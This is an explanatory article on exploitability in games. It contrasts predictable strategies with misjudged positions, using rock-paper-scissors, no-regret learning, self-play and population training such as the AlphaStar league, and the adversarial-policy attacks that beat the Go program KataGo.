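# Predictable strategies and misjudged positions as two sources of exploitability

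## Exploitability and the two ways a strong player can be beaten

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more a perfectly prepared opponent can win from it than the opponent would win if both sides played correctly. Even a strong player can be exploitable, either because its strategy is predictable or because it misjudges some positions.

A rock-paper-scissors player might play rock in half the rounds, paper in a quarter and scissors in a quarter. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, winning half the rounds, losing a quarter and tying the rest. If a win is worth one point and a loss minus one, the opponent gains an average of a quarter of a point per round for as long as the habit lasts. The player is exploitable even though he has no false beliefs about the game and knows that paper beats rock.

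Go programs can also lose by misjudging a position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using a second program trained solely to beat it. In this literature KataGo is the "victim", the fixed system under attack, and the second program is the "adversary". The adversary leads KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a large ring around other stones, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

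The rock player's weakness is strategic predictability. He judges the consequences of his options correctly but chooses among them predictably. KataGo has a blind spot, a class of situations that a learned system systematically misjudges because its representation misses a feature that matters. The representation is the internal description of a situation that the system computes and bases all its judgements on. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which human amateurs learn easily. The remedies probably differ too. The rock player should vary his moves, but a program that varies its moves still has its blind spot if it rates a doomed group as safe.

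### Strategies and the value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, introduce such games with a small betting game. Behind his back, Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it.

A pure strategy fixes every choice in advance, such as "always the left hand". In a longer game, it specifies a move for every situation that could come up. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Suppose Hider uses the left hand with probability y. Chooser then wins an average of y coins by picking left and 2(1 − y) by picking right. Hider minimizes the larger of these two amounts by making them equal, at y = 2/3. His average loss is then 2/3 of a coin whatever Chooser does. A similar calculation for Chooser shows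 that she can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 of a coin by picking left with probability 2/3.

It is no accident that the two guarantees meet. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that they do in every finite two-player zero-sum game, once players may mix:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = V = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Here x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, u is the first player's expected payoff, and V is the minimax value of the game. The left side is what the first player can secure even if her opponent knows her strategy and responds as well as possible. The right side is the most she can get when her opponent is equally careful. A pair of strategies that achieves V is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player gains nothing from knowing the probabilities an optimal opponent uses, though knowing which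 hand holds the coins would help.

### The formula, and what an attack measures

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one particular, known opponent strategy. Exploitability compares its payoff with the value of the game:

exploitability(σ) = max over σ′ of u(σ′, σ) − v*

In this formula, σ is the fixed strategy, u(σ′, σ) is the expected payoff of an opponent who answers it with σ′, and v* is what that opponent would get if both sides played optimally. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability this way, for one player at a time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two players' shortfalls, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

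In the coin game, v* is 2/3. A Hider who always uses his left hand loses one coin a turn to a Chooser who knows it, so his exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If he always uses his right hand, he loses two coins a turn and his exploitability is 4/3. The two-to-one mixture has an exploitability of zero.

Rock-paper-scissors has value 0 because the two players are in the same position. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors. Against that player, paper wins r − s on average, scissors wins p − r and rock wins s − p. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can exploit the player. They are all zero only when the player chooses each move a third of the time. However, as Timbers and colleagues point out in a footnote, a player who does this only breaks even on average against someone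 who always plays rock.

The formula for exploitability takes a maximum over every possible reply, and an actual attack is just one of those replies. The best response does at least as well as any attack, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Computing the exact value requires working through the entire game. This is barely feasible for the simplest serious form of two-player poker, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, where Timbers and colleagues put the number at about 10^170.

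A failed attack is even less informative. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own version of the chess program AlphaZero. The attackers beat a copy trained for 50,000 steps but never beat copies trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers attribute this to the attacker never getting a first win to learn from, and don't conclude that the later copies were sound.

Exploitability also has a ceiling in games that end in a win or a loss. Suppose two Go players draw lots for colours and a win counts 1 and a loss 0. By symmetry the value of the game is 1/2, so no strategy can have an exploitability above 1/2. If an attacker wins nine games in ten against a player, that player's exploitability is at least 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. A player that always resigned on move one would have an exploitability of 0.5, though it would be a far worse player. Timbers and colleagues make the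 same point about a strong chess program with one fatal line of play. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs, and Wang and colleagues track how much computation the adversary uses alongside its win rate.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also looks for non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits something specific to KataGo and hasn't simply become better at Go. It doesn't identify the kind of weakness, because non-transitivity can occur without any misjudgment, as in rock-paper-scissors.

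### Why Go does not require mixing

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pure strategy (one with no randomness) because the players choose at the same time. Go is a game of perfect information. The players take turns, both see the whole board and every previous move, and chance plays no part. Games like this always have an optimal pure strategy.

The result is usually called Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that later writers have credited him with more than he did. Zermelo asked what it means to be in a winning position and how many moves the win can take. László Kalmár clearly stated in 1928–29 that in every position either one player can force a win, or the other can, or both can avoid losing. A tactic that depends only on the current position is enough to achieve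 this.

Modern textbooks prove a finite version by backward induction, a method Zermelo did not use. We label each finished game with its winner, then work back one move at a time. A position gets the label of the player to move if she can reach a position with her label, and her opponent's label otherwise. (Draws need a third label.) Eventually the starting position gets a label too, and the player it names wins by always moving to a position with her own label.

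The rules of Go forbid repeating an earlier arrangement of the board, so the game has to end, but this means a "position" must include the record of earlier boards. White usually receives compensation for moving second, called komi, and a fractional komi such as 5.5 rules out ties. One of the two players therefore has a winning strategy from the empty board, even if nobody can compute it.

That player could publish the strategy in advance, and an opponent who read it would gain nothing, because the labels already account for every possible reply. Being predictable is not a weakness in Go if every move is sound, meaning that it never turns a won position into a lost one.

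No actual program meets that condition on a full-sized board, so predictability does help an attacker. An adversary that can run a copy of the victim can practise against it and steer towards the same blunder repeatedly. Predictability makes the blunder easier to find and repeat, but the victim still loses because the move was bad.

### The rules of Go

Readers need only a few rules of Go to follow the attacks. *The game of Go*, John Tromp's page on the rules he worked out with Bill Taylor, lists ten. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left is captured and removed from the board, however large it is.

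After a move, the opponent's groups without liberties are removed first, then any of the mover's own. The most important idea in Go tactics, the eye, follows from this order, though the word doesn't appear in the ten rules. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group. If a Black group has a single one-point eye and no other liberties, White can play there, take the last liberty and capture the group. If Black has two separate eyes, a White stone in either one leaves Black a liberty in the other, so it captures nothing and is removed because it has no liberty itself. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe unless its owner fills one in.

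A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then counts her stones plus the empty points that only her colour reaches. Before counting, human players normally agree on which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture if play went on, and remove them from the board. Most computer Go environments skip that step and score the board as it stands.

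### How an AlphaZero-style program works

Nobody found good hand-written rules for judging Go positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the knowledge had to come from machine learning, with AlphaGo starting from databases of games and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, relying on self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into AlphaZero, a single procedure for several games. KataGo follows the same outline.

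At its centre is a neural network that takes a board position s and produces two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The list p gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In these programs, p and v are two outputs of a single network, although people often speak of a policy network and a value network.

The program chooses its move with a tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search explores possible continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that the policy network favours and that lead to positions with high values. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions examined before each move. The program generally plays the move that the search visited most. Good policy and value estimates make the search very selective. AlphaZero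 examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

Training starts from a network with random settings, and the program plays itself. After each game, an update adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term pulls the value estimate towards what really happened. The second pulls the policy towards the moves the search settled on, so that the next search starts from better suggestions, and the third keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next round of games.

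The network learns everything it knows about positions from games between copies of itself. Wang and colleagues observe that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the program out of them. By the same reasoning, any remaining exploits probably involve positions that the program rarely reaches in self-play.

### The same number from different causes

Strategic predictability and blind spots both count as exploitability, and the formula does not distinguish between them. A second rock-paper-scissors player might have the same frequencies as the first, half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, but play rock so often because he wrongly thinks a win with rock counts double. The best response is still paper, and the exploitability is still a quarter of a point. Even a complete record of both players' games would not tell them apart, so one has to find out how much each player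 thinks a move is worth.

Researchers can check whether a Go program misjudged a position by reading its value network's output. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that reliably beat their own version of AlphaZero at Go. The attacker kept playing without passing until the board was almost full, and when both sides passed, the computer scoring gave it the win. The researchers could not tell from the win rate alone why this worked, so they looked at AlphaZero's evaluations and found that it had predicted a win for itself right up to the end. Their best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of its self-play training, and that later training had erased whatever it learned from them.

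## When the weakness is a predictable choice of strategy

The rock-paper-scissors player from the last section, who throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always throws paper, or about 250 points over 1,000 rounds. An opponent who always throws rock breaks even, because rock beats the player's scissors as often as it loses to his paper. One who always throws scissors loses an average of 0.25 points a round.

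In rock-paper-scissors, a player who is losing to an opponent's run of paper can go back to throwing each move a third of the time, which cuts his average loss to zero whatever the opponent does. Or he can switch to scissors, which wins a point every round for as long as the run lasts. The run is easy to notice, since someone who throws at random produces five papers in a row only once in 243 attempts. Switching wins more points but is riskier, because a player who always throws scissors loses a point a round once the opponent changes to rock.

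He learns nothing about the game from either repair. He knew every payoff from the start, and to stop losing he only has to change how often he plays each move. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) note in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that people play rock-paper-scissors competitively, and that much of the contest is studying an opponent's past matches for habits, because humans cannot choose completely at random.

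### Making the repair automatic

A no-regret learning rule makes this repair without anyone having to spot the pattern. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight, minus what the player earned. The best-known rule, Hedge, starts with equal weights on all options. In each round it picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the weight of every option by exp(η × the payoff that option would have earned in that round), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

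*Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) states the standard bound. With N options and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret satisfies

R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

The first term shrinks as η grows and the second grows with it. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

R_T / T ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

so the average regret per round goes to zero as the game goes on. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, twice the range, so the bound doubles. With three options and 1,000 rounds, the average regret is at most about 0.047 points.

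That figure applies to both of the player's repairs. Against an opponent who always throws paper, the best fixed option is scissors, which earns 1 a round, so Hedge earns at least 0.95 a round on average. With η set for 1,000 rounds, it throws scissors about 90% of the time after 50 rounds. Hedge can lose to an opponent who knows the rule and replies to its current probabilities every round. But the average payoffs of the three moves add up to zero, so some fixed move always at least breaks even. Hedge therefore loses at most 0.047 a round, compared with 0.25 for the habitual player.

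The guarantee is limited because it compares the learner only with options that never change. Suppose the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. Every fixed move then earns zero, so a learner who also earns zero has no regret, although anyone who saw the rotation would win every round. The bound is also loose in short matches. After ten rounds it allows an average regret of 0.47, which is worse than the habit Hedge was meant to correct. Hedge also needs the correct payoff of every option after every round, because it will learn to prefer the wrong moves if the payoffs are wrong.

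When both players in a zero-sum game use such a rule, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, as *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) explains. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' strategies averaged over all rounds, let ū be the first player's average payoff, and suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. The first player's regret bound means that no fixed strategy earns more than ū + ε against ȳ. The second player's regret bound means that x̄ earns at least ū − ε against any strategy. The value of the game therefore lies between ū − ε and ū + ε, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above 2ε. Poker programs use related methods to compute their near-equilibrium strategies.

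The result is about average strategies, and the strategy a learner uses in a particular round can be much worse. *Hedging in games* (2020) draws on a proof that when two Hedge learners play a zero-sum game, their current strategies move steadily away from equilibrium even while the averages approach it. With optimistic Hedge, a variant that gives extra weight to the latest round, the current strategies do converge. Anyone who trains a player with plain Hedge and then uses its latest strategy instead of the average will therefore have a predictable player.

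### How self-play goes round in circles

In self-play, the method used to train AlphaZero and KataGo, each new version usually learns by playing against the latest one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor should also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption holds exactly in games where each player v has a rating f(v) and the result of a match against w is f(v) − f(w), because anything that improves v against one opponent improves it against all of them.

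Rock-paper-scissors is at the other extreme. A program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each training run succeeds at its own task. Balduzzi and colleagues build a continuous version, the disc game, in which a player is a point in a disc and the payoff of v against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The payoff to v against w is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. The best reply to any opponent is therefore on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from the opponent. Four rounds of perfect training bring the program back to where it began. The centre ties with every point and is the equilibrium, but a learner that always tries to beat its last opponent has no reason to stop there.

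Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this general form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other. Hidden information also seems to matter a lot. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but in games like poker it can oscillate and produce a player that opponents can easily exploit. The proofs concern idealised learners, so they don't guarantee that any actual Go program reaches equilibrium.

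### Training against a population

The obvious way to keep a learner from forgetting is to keep its old versions as opponents. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new player against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. The double oracle algorithm chooses the mixture more carefully. It keeps a small set of strategies, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to that set, adds a best response to that equilibrium, and repeats.

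In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock alone and add paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium is now to play each move a third of the time. No reply beats that on average, so the algorithm stops. Self-play finds the same three moves in the same order but drops each one as it finds the next. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that rock-paper-scissors is also a worst case for double oracle, because the algorithm has to add every strategy before it can stop.

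Larger games have too many strategies to compute exact best responses, so Lanctot and colleagues' own method, policy-space response oracles, uses trained neural networks instead. It stores a set of policies for each player and plays games to fill in a table of how the policies score against each other. A "meta-solver" uses the table to assign each stored policy a probability. The method then trains a new network against opponents drawn with those probabilities and adds it to the set and the table. If the newest policy gets all the probability, the method becomes a form of self-play. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and equilibrium probabilities give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every stored policy some probability, because a network trained only against an equilibrium never learns to respond to play that the equilibrium avoids.

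Lanctot and colleagues also measured how closely ordinary training fits a player to its training partner. In a small game of laser tag, pairs of players that had learned together scored 30.44 points between them on average. When the players came from separate but identical training runs, the score fell to 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the most demanding map the loss was 71.7%. A parallel version of their method reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. The scores don't show why the players did badly with new partners. They may have relied on the old partner's habits, or they may have misread situations that the old partner never created.

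In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, exploitability fell quickly under the population methods and then levelled off. A version of fictitious play ended up less exploitable but won less from weak fixed opponents. The rock-paper-scissors player faces the same trade-off, since playing each move a third of the time is safer but playing scissors wins more.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a different way to choose training opponents. Each player that the equilibrium uses trains only against the players it already beats or ties. Training rock against scissors makes it better at beating scissors, whereas training it against paper, which beats it, makes it more like scissors and reduces the population's variety. The method beat self-play, fictitious play and double oracle on two games of resource allocation. Self-play came last when only its final player counted, but in one of the games, Colonel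 Blotto, it slightly outperformed fictitious play and double oracle once the researchers kept all its past players as a population. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping past players.

### The AlphaStar league

The largest test of the idea was AlphaStar, a program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. An early version played professionals in January 2019. DeepMind (2019), which built the program, drew the agents for those matches from an equilibrium mixture. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final system, a "league" of twelve learning agents that trained for 44 days. Almost 900 frozen copies of these agents were saved as opponents.

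Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and these were the ones meant to play humans. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and half on past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to older main players that the agent could no longer beat, if there were any. When an agent A drew a past opponent B, it did so with a probability proportional to

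(1 − P[A beats B])^p

so that it met difficult opponents often and never met one it always beat. With p = 2, for example, an agent that beats one opponent in 90% of games and another in 40% gives the second about 97% of its time. Vinyals and colleagues give the reason: an exploit is a strong but rare counter-strategy, and an agent that trains against an equal mixture can afford to ignore it.

The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human games. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. Exploiters only had to find strategies that the main agents would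 then have to learn to counter, so they didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general.

The team tested the parts of this design on a smaller scale, with one map and one race. They compared the main agents by Elo, a rating computed from match results. They compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which scores one population against another when each uses its best mix of players.

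| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the first and last rows means the stronger player would win about 84% of games. A second experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, far above the 1,143 of fictitious play, but its average win rate against its hardest past version was only 46%, compared with 69% for fictitious play. Combining self-play with the weighted choice of past opponents gave 1,540 and 71%. Self-play alone produced a strong player that could no longer reliably beat some of its past versions, a weakness hardly visible in its Elo rating.

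AlphaStar's final rating was above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable it would be if the same people played it repeatedly. They stopped one round of testing after 50 games because players had worked out which account it was. A human who played it a hundred times and studied the recordings might have found habits that could not be seen in the ladder games.

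The paper also uses "blind spots" in a broader sense than here, for strategies that no member of the league can beat. An exploiter may win because the main agents choose predictably or because they misjudge what they see, and the win rates look the same in both cases. Some researchers have also proposed population training to fix blind spots in the narrower sense.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these methods need. *TStarBot-X* (2020) set up an AlphaStar-style league that consumed data at about a thirtieth of the original's rate and generated it at a seventy-third. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys the many variants of policy-space response oracles. Filling in the table of results is one of the most computationally demanding steps, since every new policy has to play all the others, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove those games. In *Code-Space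 Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the new policies in a form that people can read.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that in games people enjoy, cycles are more common at some levels of skill than at others. If they were equally common at every level, a league would need ever more players to keep improving. Czarnecki and colleagues picture the strategies of such a game as a spinning top, where height represents general skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

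"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" shows how large the middle can be by proving that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof constructs the cycle from programs that spend the opening spelling out an identification number with stones, each on its own half of the board. Each program reads its opponent's number and looks up in a fixed table which of the two is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins, it can contain a cycle of this size. These programs don't misjudge positions, but no human would play like them, as the researchers acknowledge.

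The narrowing towards the top is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested on samples. For each board game, they created about 1,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying the search depth and random seed, and played them against each other. They then found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, removed the strategies in that mixture to form the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and small near the top. In a simple learning experiment on the same data, small populations kept cycling among strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best ones.

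Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycling among players rated between 1300 and 1700, roughly the level of club players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Wang and colleagues offer their attack on KataGo as a counterexample to the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. If the claim were true, matches involving a program that beats professionals should be mostly transitive, but KataGo loses to their adversary, which most amateurs beat. In a collection of just KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, each beats one of the others, so the equilibrium uses all three, and the clustering method would oddly put the amateur in the top cluster beside KataGo.

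KataGo is superhuman but still far from perfect play, so the spinning top may narrow somewhere above it. But this defense gives up most of the claim's practical value, since nobody knows how far above the best programs the narrow part begins. Sampling is also a problem, because Czarnecki and colleagues collected strategies by varying search settings, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a player specifically to find a weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that a strategy that looks inferior may be part of a cycle nobody has fully observed.

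### Cycles that come only from predictable choice

The claim is easier to defend if it covers only cycles that arise from predictable choices. KataGo's defeats then no longer count against the claim, because they come from misjudging a doomed group as safe. The experiments also fit this narrower claim. Eight of the nine games were small board games, such as Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and their players used search without any learned evaluation. Those players could not have failed as KataGo does, because its failure comes from what its network has learned.

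For Go, though, the narrower claim is true almost by definition, because being predictable does not hurt a player whose every move is sound. If two players never gave away a won position, each would win with the favoured colour. They would tie over two games with colours swapped, and no third player could beat either of them over two such games.

In games with hidden or simultaneous choices, where being predictable is itself a weakness, the claim can fail outright. Czarnecki and colleagues include Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their units among several fields. Its clusters keep growing towards the top, because strong play means mixing over more and more divisions. Three-card Kuhn poker seems to behave in the same way. The researchers treat both as games designed for theorists to study, outside the class they are describing. But the clusters contain only deterministic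 strategies, so the cycles near the top of Blotto consist of skilled players who each always divide their units the same way.

StarCraft II, the ninth game, is the only one in the main test with hidden information. Its data came from AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape they found may reflect how AlphaStar trained more than the game itself. Within the league, the equilibrium mixture gave more weight to recent players and the main exploiters won less as training went on, which suggests that cycling declined with skill. But those exploiters were reset after a limited number of training steps, and no human opponent had the chance to study AlphaStar over a long series of games.

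## Misjudged positions and the attack on KataGo

Human players had far more time to study KataGo than they had to study AlphaStar. Since 2019, enthusiasts and professionals have practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with large rings of stones before they trained a second program to look for ways to beat it.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

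During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and its advantage comes from preparation. Wang and colleagues gave it "gray-box" access to KataGo, so it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the result, but could not see the numbers inside the network. They also froze KataGo, so it did not learn from its defeats. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it.

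The adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, a method called "victim-play". It learns only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The tree search also has to change. In self-play, a program's search can choose the opponent's moves the same way as its own, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary faces a much stronger player that chooses moves differently, so whenever its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. On its own turns, it searches as usual with its own network. The search can therefore rate a position highly even if it is lost against good play, provided KataGo is likely to answer badly.

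This model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays straight from its network, but it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. A more accurate version of the attack runs KataGo's whole search at each of these points. If KataGo gets 1,000 visits a move, the adversary's search then takes about 1,000 times as much compute, so the researchers mostly used the simpler version.

The adversary's network starts with random settings, and a random player loses practically every game to KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore had the network also learn to predict details such as who will own each point, so that it could learn something even from lost games. They also started it against easy opponents. In the main attack, the first was an early, weak KataGo network playing without search. The adversary played eleven networks in turn, moving on each time it won more than half its games. Wang and colleagues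 then raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits a move to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each step.

### The pass attack

The first adversary this process produced wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. In a typical game, it plays Black, secures the bottom right corner and lets KataGo take nearly everything else. It also leaves some stones that a human would regard as dead inside KataGo's territory. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

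Under the computer rules, Black scores its stones and the empty points in its corner. White scores its stones but not the empty points around them, because those points also border Black's stray stones and so count for neither player.

Without any search, KataGo's network plays about as well as a weak professional, and this adversary beat it in 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network predicted a win rate of 98.6% for the adversary, which won 98.8% of these games. Even a neural network much smaller than KataGo's can evidently learn to evaluate such positions.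 Wang and colleagues suspect that hardly any similar positions came up in KataGo's self-play.

Some people thought that KataGo was just following human etiquette, since a person would also pass here and expect the opponent to concede the dead stones. KataGo does have optional features of this kind, but the researchers had switched them off. The network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under at least as often as on any others. It trained on many sets of rules, though, and its creator, David Wu, estimated that these made up between a few percent and 20% of its training.

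Wang and colleagues tested whether the early pass caused the defeats by adding a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory it cannot lose. The patched KataGo won all 1,600 games against the adversary and was about as strong as the unpatched version in ordinary play.

The patch has its own weakness, though. In a standoff called "seki", two opposing groups share their last two liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. When nothing else is left to play, a player should pass, which the patched KataGo cannot do. Another adversary, with a different starting network, learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched version consistently, but it lost to the unpatched one.

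### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced the attack on rings. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, went through a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

The adversary's opening moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group, which looks dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that leaving the centre helps the adversary later, because KataGo is more likely to ignore moves in an area where it is already strong.

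At move 74, the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones to surround the nearby black stones, which takes more than a hundred moves. Meanwhile, KataGo links its own stones into a ring, with white stones both inside and outside it. Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with one simple move and win by a huge margin. Someone who has played Go for a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary plays move 189, and KataGo can no longer save the ring or recover in the remaining 109 moves.

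The adversary wins and loses by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, the project's page of game records, lists ten games against a patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost no territory if the capture fails.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured it but did not, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo played without searching and so would not defend in time. In the other six, KataGo escaped, usually with moves that also made sense as routine ways to finish a won game, so these escapes are weak evidence that KataGo detected the threat.

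After about 220 million training steps, the adversary usually surrounded a large KataGo group that was short of liberties and left many single stones around it for KataGo to capture. KataGo failed to detect that the group was nearly out of liberties, and often filled in one of the last two itself. Only some of these groups were rings. By about 270 million steps, attacking rings had become the adversary's main method. Unlike the earlier method, it later worked against KataGo with search. KataGo therefore seems to have trouble with liberties in other groups too, but the trouble is worst with rings.

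One of the weakest KataGo networks held up better against the earlier method than the strongest one. Pelrine doesn't think the weak network understood the positions any better. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the large group.

### The cost of the attack and the strength of the attacker

Wang and colleagues measure computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on a single V100 graphics processor. The pass adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train and the cyclic adversary about 2,223. The researchers estimate that KataGo's strongest network took at least 15,881, so the adversaries used about 0.13% and 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo searching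 4,096 positions per move.

The difference in training looks even larger when measured in games. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, compared with nearly 57 million for KataGo. Most of the adversary's computation went into running KataGo's deep searches late in the adversary's training.

The researchers' adversaries were very weak Go players. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. According to *Human games*, another page of the project's records, he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

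The adversary was at some disadvantage in the games against humans, because its search still modelled its opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because their adversaries did badly even against KataGo networks they hadn't been trained to beat.

### Other programs and human attackers

The team then played the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack, a member of the team calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250.

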